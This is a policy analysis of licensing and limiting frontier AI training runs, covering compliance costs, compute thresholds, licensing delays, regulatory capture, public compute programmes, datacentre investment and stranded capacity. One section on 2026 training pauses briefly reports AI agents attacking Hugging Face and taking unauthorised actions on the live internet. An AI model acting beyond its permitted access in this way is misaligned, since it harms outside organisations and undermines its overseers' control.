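A licence that costs every applicant the same amount burdens small developers more. Belfield expects compliance to be a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model, but gives no estimate. Nobody can measure the cost of a training licence until a regulator issues one, but it is possible to calculate how large the cost would have to be to matter.

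Suppose an application costs $10m, including staff, outside assessors and extra security. The rents below again assume H100s at $2.74 an hour and 40% utilisation.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Rent for the chips | $10m compared with the rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | $1.9m | Over five times as much |
| 10²⁵ | $19m | 53% |
| 10²⁶ | $190m | 5% |
| 10²⁷ | $1.9bn | 0.5% |

A $10m licence application would rarely stop a developer from going ahead with a 10²⁶ FLOP run, since an investor willing to pay $190m to rent the compute would probably pay another $10m. The application's share of total spending would be even smaller, because developers also pay for researchers, experiments and failed runs. If the application cost $100m, though, it would add about half to the compute bill for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but only about 5% for a run ten times larger. Belfield's claim is therefore plausible for the largest runs,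 provided the regulator keeps its demands modest.

No university would pay $10m for permission to do a $19,000 run, so a regulator using MIRI's thresholds would need a much simpler form of approval. MIRI's draft invites exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, which would help some small developers.

### Can a threshold exempt small developers?

Supporters of licensing reply that most companies will never come near the threshold. Belfield thinks that only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year. On this view, the rule would apply only to firms that can easily afford it.

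Cheaper compute weakens this reply. If the price of a FLOP halved every two years, a 10²⁶ run would cost about $24m in six years, and the $10m application would add 42% to the rent. Many more firms could then afford the run, and the licence would be a serious obstacle for them. (H100 rents actually rose in 2026, so the timing is uncertain.)

A regulator could raise the threshold as compute gets cheaper, as Belfield intends. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department increase its compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, just as they are a reason to cut a cap on permits. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, matching today's 10²⁶ run would cost about $7m in three years at current rental prices.

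The regulator could then keep the threshold high, which would spare small firms but let them train models as capable as the ones it used to examine. Or it could lower the threshold and apply the same $10m cost to $7m runs. The better choice depends largely on how dangerous today's most capable models are. If they are fairly safe, the regulator can let them fall out of the scheme and concentrate on the newest and largest models. If they are already dangerous, small firms will eventually need supervision too.

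**A revenue test** avoids part of this problem. When California's legislature was considering SB 53, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that a revenue threshold of $100m would avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The final law raised the threshold to $500m. The committee (2025) later noted that developers meeting only the compute threshold would have to publish a high-level transparency report.

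Revenue is a poor measure of danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, a laboratory that had spent $5bn and sold nothing would have only the lightest duties, even if it had trained the most capable model. It would still be subject to an emergency order, but the government would know less about it. Spending alone would be a better test for such firms, since a $10m application would be a small burden for a firm that had spent $1bn.

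### What waiting costs

Delay could hurt new developers much more than the paperwork would. With 50,000 H100s, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run takes 58 days, so a 90-day licence review would last longer than the training.

A start-up that has already reserved those chips would pay about $3.3m a day for them while it waited for a licence. A 90-day wait would cost $296m, more than the $190m rent for the run itself. The start-up could avoid this expense by applying before its reservation began, or by subletting the chips if its contract allowed. But when chips are scarce, it can't easily choose when its reservation starts. An established developer can use its chips to serve customers while it waits, and it has revenue from its existing models.

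The wait for a licence would depend partly on the regulator's staff. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an obvious candidate to test models, has a budget of $15m a year. A proposal would raise this to $100m and allow CAISI to pay experts more than normal government salaries (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Even the larger budget is only about half the cost of renting the compute for one 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

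Money wouldn't immediately solve the problem, because the regulator would also need reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules because its main requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. Under a licensing law, a regulator without agreed methods would either take a long time to assess applications or ask each developer to propose its own methods. Proposing methods would be much easier for large developers, because they already have teams that write safety evaluations.

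A government could promise automatic approval if the regulator missed its deadline. This would protect start-ups from indefinite delays, but it would also let through dangerous runs that the regulator had been too busy to review. Belfield's gradual approach seems safer, because a regulator could collect safety cases for several years before developers needed its approval.

Approving developers instead of individual runs would also reduce delay. A licensed developer could start several runs without applying again, and could spread the cost of its application over all of them. But this would most help the developers that do the most runs. A new developer would still have to wait before its first run, when it had no record to show the regulator and no other model to sell.

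### Limits on the number of licences

None of these proposals limits the number of developers that may qualify. A regulator could still impose a limit in practice, for example by refusing new applicants on the grounds that the country already has enough frontier developers. Each refusal would protect existing developers from competition, even if applying were cheap and fast.

Most American states apply this kind of rule to hospitals. Under a certificate-of-need law, a hospital that wants to add beds or buy certain expensive equipment must first convince officials that the area needs them. New York passed the first such law in 1964, and a 1974 federal law pushed most other states to follow. One reason was a fear of overbuilding, since insurers then reimbursed hospitals for their costs and a hospital could recover the expense of beds that duplicated its neighbour's. Congress repealed the federal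 requirement in the 1980s, but about 35 states still have some version of the law.

Salkever and Bice (1976), in *The Impact of Certificate-of-Need Controls on Hospital Investment*, found that early certificate-of-need laws did not reduce total investment. Hospitals added fewer beds but spent more on new services and equipment. Similarly, when Canada's halibut licences limited the number of boats, owners bought better gear. A training licence would probably also shift some spending towards inference, smaller runs and research on algorithms.

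Certificate-of-need laws restricted entry in some markets. *Certificate-of-Need Regulation and Entry* (Ford and Kaserman, 1993) found that fewer dialysis clinics opened in states with such laws. In many states, existing providers may formally oppose a newcomer's application, which gives them an easy way to delay it. The laws also saved less money than hoped. *Does Removing Certificate-of-Need Regulations Lead to a Surge in Health Care Spending?* (Conover and Sloan, 1998) found no surge in health care spending in states that had repealed their laws.

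A rule that keeps some entrants out does not always do net harm. In 1996 Pennsylvania repealed its certificate-of-need law, which had required hospitals to get state approval for new heart surgery units, and more hospitals began to offer the surgery. *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry* (Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad, 2010) found that the best surgeons then did a larger share of the operations. But each new unit was expensive to set up, and the paper estimated that the costs and benefits roughly cancelled out. This fits Mankiw and Whinston's theory that some entrants mostly duplicate what existing firms do. If several AI developers would otherwise train near-identical models, the loss from a licence that discouraged one of them might be smaller than critics suppose.

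Unlike AI developers, hospitals serve mainly local patients and are paid mostly by insurers, so we can learn little about AI from the size of the effects. The way the laws restricted entry is more relevant. Regulators asked whether the market needed another provider, and existing providers could argue that it didn't. A training licence could avoid both problems if regulators considered only safety and competitors had no right to object.

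### Influence over the regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. Frontier AI seems vulnerable to capture because a handful of companies employ most of the people who understand the largest models, and a regulator would need their help to write its tests.

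The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that Anthropic, an AI developer, has circulated a bill under which only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the request of the Commerce Department. The government would need to show an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in damage. These figures are almost the same as those in the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53, though critics have called the bill's standards high. The bill's main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that it takes the decision away from the Secretary of Commerce.

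This would weaken the regulator but do little to keep out Anthropic's competitors, since a new developer would get the same protection from sudden orders. Anthropic had a recent reason to want that protection. The company says that US export restrictions cut off access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 and that it restored access on 1 July. The draft is good evidence that developers try to shape the rules, but weaker evidence for Stigler's theory, which would predict a bill that made entry harder.

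The outside verifiers may be easier to influence than the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would choose and hire its own verifier. Few companies have spent $10bn on AI development in three years, so a verifier that lost one client might lose much of its income. Anthropic's draft would ban payments that depend on the verifier's findings, but a developer could still switch verifiers the following year. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit office to report annually on whether verifiers were independent. Assigning verifiers to developers at random, or paying them from a common fund, would address the problem more directly.

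A single federal rule would help small firms by sparing them from following several state laws, which large companies can manage more easily. But it would also hurt them by giving large developers only one set of officials to persuade. The Jacobs bill would avoid that problem by letting states adopt stronger protections, though firms would then have more rules to follow.

### Can public compute make up the difference?

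Some governments try to reduce concentration directly by giving smaller users free or subsidised compute. The three best-known programmes serve different groups and offer very different amounts.

| Programme | Capacity | Who can use it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | A pilot since 2024 that shares machines from government agencies and companies | Mainly researchers and teachers, chosen from written proposals | Free |
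| EU AI Factories | 19 sites selected by late 2025; the largest machine has about 24,000 chips | Start-ups, small companies and researchers, with simpler applications for small awards | Free for eligible research and innovation |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 chips at private providers by late 2025 | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | About 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour after subsidy |

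A government task force asked in 2023 for $2.6bn to run NAIRR for six years. That is less than a third of the $8.2bn that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for one 200-megawatt private campus. The pilot is smaller than the task force wanted and depends partly on contributions from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, so it does little to make researchers independent of the largest firms. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office describes legislation that would establish NAIRR in law and open it to small businesses and non-profits as well as universities.

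The EU's middle category of award goes up to 50,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 7 × 10²² FLOP on chips like the H100. That is less than a thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. An award of this size would let a start-up adapt an existing model or train a small one. Under MIRI's treaty, a start-up that used the whole award on one training run would already need advance approval.

India has been more willing to concentrate its support. In 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam to build an Indian language model and allotted it 4,096 H100s, more than a tenth of the programme's chips, for six months. At 40% utilisation they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, which is above the EU's threshold and about a quarter of the FRONTIER Act's. The support led to models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which Sarvam released in early 2026. But these releases don't show whether the programme made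 the market less concentrated, and neither do the counts of users and projects that such programmes publish.

Private clusters can be much larger than IndiaAI's entire pool. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus would hold roughly 100,000 GPUs, more than twice as many as IndiaAI's providers together offered in late 2025. Meta's 2-gigawatt Hyperion site could power about 1.4 million H100s. If IndiaAI's 38,000 chips were all H100s in a single building, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would occupy all of them for 76 days. The EU has announced plans for a few "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, which would be large enough for such a run but would have to divide their time among many users.

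Public compute programmes can therefore support university research and specialised models, but at this size they can't create many rivals to the largest developers. They could do more to offset the burden of licensing. Paying the $10m application cost for each of ten start-ups would take $100m, about half the cost of renting compute for one 10²⁶ run. The programmes could also give compute to independent researchers who test models for the regulator, since a test needs far less compute than a training run.

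## Would a limit on training stop investment in datacentres?

A limit on large training runs would reduce but not eliminate the income from a new datacentre, because its owner could still use the chips to serve customers. Whether a firm would still build the datacentre depends on how much income it would lose and for how long. It also depends on whether owners of existing datacentres would get a share of any future cap.

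### A $10bn datacentre with a two-year licence

Suppose a datacentre costs $10bn and lasts five years. After running costs, it brings in $3bn a year if its owner has a training licence, and $1.2bn a year from other uses, such as inference, if not. The licence lasts two years, and the regulator then decides whether to renew it for the other three. With a 60% chance of renewal, each of those three years brings in an average of 0.6 × $3bn + 0.4 × $1.2bn, or $2.28bn. The table ignores discounting.

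| Licence and other use | First two years | Last three years | Expected revenue | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain licence for all five years | $6bn | $9bn | $15bn | $5bn |
| 60% chance of renewal, with other use | $6bn | $6.84bn | $12.84bn | $2.84bn |
| 40% chance of renewal, with other use | $6bn | $5.76bn | $11.76bn | $1.76bn |
| 40% chance of renewal, no other use | $6bn | $3.6bn | $9.6bn | −$0.4bn |
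| No licence at all, with other use | $2.4bn | $3.6bn | $6bn | −$4bn |

Without the other use, the firm should build only if the chance of renewal is above 44%. The other use lowers that threshold to about 7%.

The last row shows that a permanent ban could stop construction while existing datacentres stayed in use. A firm wouldn't spend $10bn to earn $6bn, but if it had already spent the money, it would keep running the datacentre to earn $1.2bn a year.

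The length of the limit matters too. If the firm couldn't train for the first two years but could for the last three, it would earn $11.4bn and still build. With a three-year limit it would earn only $9.6bn. In practice a short limit might matter even less, because an American datacentre takes about two years to build. A firm that started building on the first day of a two-year limit would open just as the limit ended. If it expected a somewhat longer limit, it could finish the building and order the chips later.

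The threshold determines how much training income a datacentre could lose. A ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as in MIRI's draft treaty, would rule out far more of a large datacentre's training than a ban above 10²⁷.

### Waiting for the rules

A firm may put off building even when it expects a profit, as Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Their argument applies when a firm can't get its money back after investing, can invest later, and will learn something important in the meantime. By building now, the firm gives up the chance to decide with better information. That chance has value, so an expected profit just above zero isn't enough to justify building immediately.

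Suppose that in a year's time a legislature will vote on a permanent ban on large training runs, and the ban has a 40% chance of passing. A firm that opens its $10bn datacentre today makes $5bn if the ban fails. If it passes, the firm earns $3bn in the first year and $1.2bn in each of the next four, and loses $2.2bn overall. Its expected profit is

0.6 × $5bn − 0.4 × $2.2bn = $2.12bn

The firm could instead wait for the vote and build only if the ban fails. Suppose the delay costs it $0.5bn, which is close to Carnegie's estimate for a 100-megawatt site. With a 60% chance that the ban fails, its expected profit is 0.6 × $4.5bn, or $2.7bn, so it should wait. Building now is profitable on average if the ban has up to a 69% chance of passing, but it is more profitable than waiting only if that chance is below about 19%.

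Two things could change this decision. If the delay cost the firm $2bn because rivals took its customers, waiting would be worth only $1.8bn and the firm should build now. If the datacentre could earn $1.75bn a year from inference, it would break even under the ban, so the firm would have no loss to avoid by waiting.

The details of the ban matter just as much. If it exempted datacentres that were already open, a firm that built now would make at least $5bn whatever the legislature decided. It would make more if the ban passed, because few other firms could train models. The prospect of a vote could therefore delay construction or speed it up, depending on whether the bill included this exemption.

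### Could customers use the spare chips?

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates from Anthropic's published figures that paying customers account for at most 27% to 38% of the company's compute spending. If a limit on training freed the rest, paid use would have to grow to between 2.6 and 3.7 times its present level to fill the same machines.

That growth could happen quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16bn in the first half of 2025 to $16.3bn in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, but even at that rate revenue would reach 2.6 to 3.7 times today's level in eight to eleven months. Revenue is only a rough guide to compute use, which will grow faster than revenue if prices keep falling.

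Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If customers spend more each quarter because the models improve, demand could stop growing soon after training stops. But customers may choose the newest model only because it is the best one on sale. If so, a limit that applied to every developer would give them no reason to leave today's best model, because no better one would be released.

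A limit in one country would be riskier for that country's developers. The same article cites an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable models trail the leading private ones by only about four months. Foreign developers could soon offer better or much cheaper models, and the spare chips might then have few customers.

If all developers moved their chips to inference at once, prices would also fall. The $1.2bn in the example would then be too high, perhaps by a lot.

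### A model of freed compute

Gan's paper models a related question. In the model, a developer's AI can already automate coding, and the developer needs 18 months at full speed to build AI that outperforms top experts. The developer uses 50% of its compute for research on more capable models, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. A regulator wants more safety research and has to take the compute from either customers or capability research.

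The cheaper source depends on what happens when capability research finishes and its compute becomes free. In one case, customers can use all of the freed compute and their share rises to 95%. In the other, they can use none of it and stay at 45%. The value of the service grows with the square root of the compute. In the main comparison the regulator has already cut the customers' share to 35.2% to pay for safety research, so finishing raises the value of their service by

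√(0.95/0.352) − 1 ≈ 64%, or √(0.45/0.352) − 1 ≈ 13%

The break-even point is 34%. If the freed compute is useful to customers, they lose a lot when research slows, so the regulator should take the compute from their present share. If it isn't useful to them, the regulator should take some from capability research as well. These results depend on the assumed shares. Gan finds that if the research share is as high as Anthropic's accounts imply, taking compute from capability research causes the smaller loss in both cases.

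A limit on training would free compute immediately, whereas in this model compute becomes free only when research is complete. If the freed chips can't serve customers, customers lose little from a slowdown because they had less to gain from the completion of research, but a datacentre owner would lose money on those chips.

The model cannot show whether a limit would reduce construction, because it assumes that installed compute doubles every six months whatever the regulator does. Gan defends this assumption by pointing out that developers commit to compute years before they use it. A developer with idle chips "would eventually build less", but only after the 30 months that the paper compares. The assumption is reasonable for a short limit, but it would probably be wrong over ten years, because firms would have time to change their plans.

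### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' computers. These pauses are the closest thing to a test of whether a limit on training would stop investment in datacentres, although they were short and voluntary.

OpenAI first paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said this had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later reported that it had restarted its large frontier run on 28 August. In September, a research model got limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company again stopped training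 its most capable models. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and ended on 1 October.

Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents that led to the pause, including one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a British government test. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

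Neither company appears to have cut its capacity plans because of the pauses. Between May and October, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5bn for computing capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Payments will reach about $3.1bn a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. The article doesn't break down the total by date, so some of it may have been agreed before the pause.

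OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that the company would go ahead with its American datacentres (The Indian Express, *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*). Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that the company had discussed changing its capacity expectations for 2027 because of the elections and local restrictions on datacentres.

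We would expect this from such short pauses. If a pause stopped training at the $10bn datacentre in the example for two weeks, the datacentre would lose about $69m, or 0.7% of its cost. No sensible firm would cancel a five-year investment over that. So we can learn very little from the pauses about how firms would respond to a legal limit that lasted for years.

### One investor's estimate

Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs at Bayesian Investor, has estimated how a much harsher pause would affect share prices. In his 2026 scenario, an international agency severely restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. His median estimate is that the S&P 500 would immediately fall by 27.8%. AI sectors would fall by 34% to 69%.

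| Sector | Immediate change | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Chipmakers | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| AI applications | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Largest cloud companies | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Companies outside AI | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Whole index | −27.8% | −17.6% |

These figures are one investor's judgement, quantified with a model he wrote. He assumes that the pause cuts spending on training by 90% and slows progress in AI capabilities by a factor of five. In his model, some of the chips move to inference as compute gets cheaper, and after the pause, progress resumes at half the speed it would have had without regulation. He also assumes that without a pause, markets in 2028 would expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040.

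Even under these assumptions, AI revenue falls only slightly, from $930bn in 2027 to $911bn in 2028, then rises to $1.22tn in 2029. Shares fall because investors had expected revenue to grow much faster, so a crash of this size wouldn't mean that existing datacentres had no customers. Chipmakers lose more than cloud companies in these estimates, which is plausible because chipmakers depend on new orders, while cloud companies already own chips they can rent out.

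His result depends on how important AI is to the economy and how much of its value requires new training runs. With low values for both, the index falls by 18.9%, and with high values it falls by 35.9%. The length of the pause makes much less difference. The index falls by 27.5% with a one-year pause and by 29.6% with a four-year pause, presumably because he expects slower progress long after either pause ends. Datacentre owners would care far more about the length, because their chips earn money for only a few years.

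The most doubtful assumption is the 30% growth. If investors don't expect an economic boom, they have much less to lose from a pause. The model also implies a loss of $840tn in the value of AI companies, more than 11 times what the whole index is worth in the scenario. The headline fall can't follow directly from that figure, so it must depend heavily on his other choices.

A fall in share prices is also not the same as a loss to the economy. Investors would move some of their money from AI companies to other firms, which might build things that people value. The baseline may also be too optimistic about share prices, since even without a pause, AI that replaced large numbers of workers could cause political trouble that lowered them.

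McCluskey has interests on both sides. Shares in the memory-chip maker Micron made up about a third of his wealth when he answered readers' comments. But he was also selling AI shares partly because he feared a pause, and he has given money to groups preparing for one.

### Would spare capacity cause a jump later?

Some critics of a pause on training worry that if firms kept buying chips while it lasted, the first training run afterwards might be far larger than any before. The unused potential is known as a hardware overhang.

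If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a two-year pause would leave developers with 16 times as much as they started with. They could then increase the compute they use for training 16-fold in one step. Without the pause, they would have made the same increase in four doublings and could have looked for dangerous behaviour after each one.

Better algorithms would make the jump bigger. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, as estimated, two years of small-scale research would let each chip do the work of nine. Combined with 16 times as much compute, this would be equivalent to 144 times as much. That is probably an overestimate, because researchers would find it harder to improve their methods without large runs to test them on.

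The pause itself makes the increase in developers' compute more sudden, without giving them more than they would otherwise have had. In return, researchers and governments get two more years to prepare. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much they could learn in those two years, compared with how much they would have learned from the smaller models that developers skip.

There is some tension between this argument and the fear that a pause would ruin investment. If firms stopped ordering chips, they would have few spare ones when the pause ended. If compute only doubled over the two years, for instance, developers would have twice as much and not 16 times. A pause can't both stop construction and leave behind a huge stock of new chips. (Firms could order cheaper and better chips afterwards, but factories would need time to make them.)

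Customers might also be using the spare capacity, in which case a developer that wanted it for training would have to cut them off or outbid them. Either way, a regulator could prevent most of the jump by raising the limit in stages. If the limit doubled every six months, it would take two years to reach 16 times its original level.

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for examples of such an overhang in other technologies and concluded that there were none. A reader of the post objected that progress in many technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, so a pause stops progress, whereas AI may depend more on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good objection, because many customers buy better chips for purposes unrelated to frontier training. The lack of historical examples is therefore only weak evidence about AI.

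Gan's model contains a milder version of the effect. If the developer halves the share of its compute that goes to capability research, it finishes 4.1 months late. It would finish 7.5 months late if the stock of compute didn't grow, but chips that arrive during the slowdown make up for part of the delay.

### Limiting use or limiting construction

A government that feared an overhang could limit construction instead of training, as Plan A does by capping the production of compute. The two limits would leave very different amounts of capacity. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for training. Without a limit, the total would double every six months and half would still go to training.

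| Rule for two years | Installed at the end | Used for training | Available for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| Training capped at 50 | Up to 1,600 | 50 | Up to 1,550 |
| Construction frozen | 100 | Up to 100 | Whatever training leaves |

Under the training cap, firms would build all 1,600 units only if revenue from inference covered their cost. The cap does the least harm to customers, who might even get cheaper compute. But a regulator would have to check continuously how the chips were being used, and a developer that broke the rules in the second year would have far more compute to do it with.

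A freeze on construction is easier to check, since a large datacentre is hard to hide. It would also limit the jump afterwards, because new datacentres take about two years to build. But developers could still move existing chips from serving customers to training, so the largest training run could still be twice today's size. As with a local moratorium, owners of existing chips would collect higher rents, and firms that expected the freeze would hurry to build before it started.

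Investors fear limits on construction. American shares lost about $2.5tn in one day after the November 2026 elections, when the Democrats' victory raised the prospect of slower datacentre building, according to The Indian Express. This is a poor estimate of the lasting cost, because it covers one day's trading during a wider fall in AI shares.

It would also be hard to tell how much of a future slowdown a training limit had caused, because projects already face other obstacles. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026) cites a count of at least 47 large American projects that companies delayed or withdrew, or opponents blocked, in 2026. More than 1,000 communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure that year, and smaller cloud companies were finding it harder to borrow.

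### Who pays for stranded capacity?

Capacity is stranded when a rule change stops it from earning back its cost. Under a limit on training, the AI developer might lose more than the datacentre's owner, because many developers have promised to pay for compute whether they use it or not. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450bn for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. Most of these contracts can't be cancelled. They include commitments of $111bn to Google and $110bn to Amazon, which Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage".

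Other totals range from $417bn to $807bn, partly because some include contracts that Anthropic can cancel or that depend on delivery. Even the lowest equals nearly 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the pace of early 2026. If a limit stopped that revenue from growing, Anthropic might be unable to pay, and the cloud companies and their lenders would then bear the loss. Until then, the owners would keep collecting rent and have little reason to stop building capacity they had already sold.

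A freeze on construction would hurt builders sooner than a limit on training would. According to Hindustan Times, some customers can cancel their contracts if a datacentre is late. A builder delayed by a freeze could therefore lose its customer while still owing money on a half-finished site.

Governments could compensate firms for these losses. That would reduce opposition to a limit and reassure investors that useful capacity is safe to build. But firms that know they will be compensated have less reason to avoid risky projects. The economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro made this point about land in *The Taking of Land* (1984). An owner who expects full payment if the state takes the land will ignore that risk when deciding what to build.

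The same would be true of the $10bn datacentre with a 40% chance of renewal and no other use. Its expected revenue is $9.6bn, so nobody should build it. If the government promised to replace all the revenue lost when a licence wasn't renewed, the firm would get $15bn for certain and would build it. Taxpayers would have a 60% chance of paying $9bn, or $5.4bn on average. A promise to repay only the unrecovered part of the cost, $6bn after two years, would still raise the firm's expected income to $13.2bn.

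A cut-off date would help, as it would with grandfathered quotas. The government could compensate firms only for what they spent before it announced the limit, though the announcement would have to come as a surprise.

Longer licences would also deal with the problem. If the licence lasted as long as the chips, the firm in the example could count on its $15bn. But the regulator would then find it harder to respond if a new kind of model turned out to be dangerous in the third year, unless it kept the power to cancel licences and compensated firms when it did.

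Germany's phase-out of nuclear power shows how a court might divide the losses. In 2010 the government let nuclear power stations run for longer, but it reversed the decision in 2011 after the Fukushima disaster. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the phase-out was largely lawful, but that the companies deserved compensation for investments they had made because of the extension and for some generating rights they could no longer use. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4bn. By similar reasoning, an AI developer would have a weak claim if its two-year licence ran out on schedule, but a much stronger one if the regulator cancelled the licence after six months.
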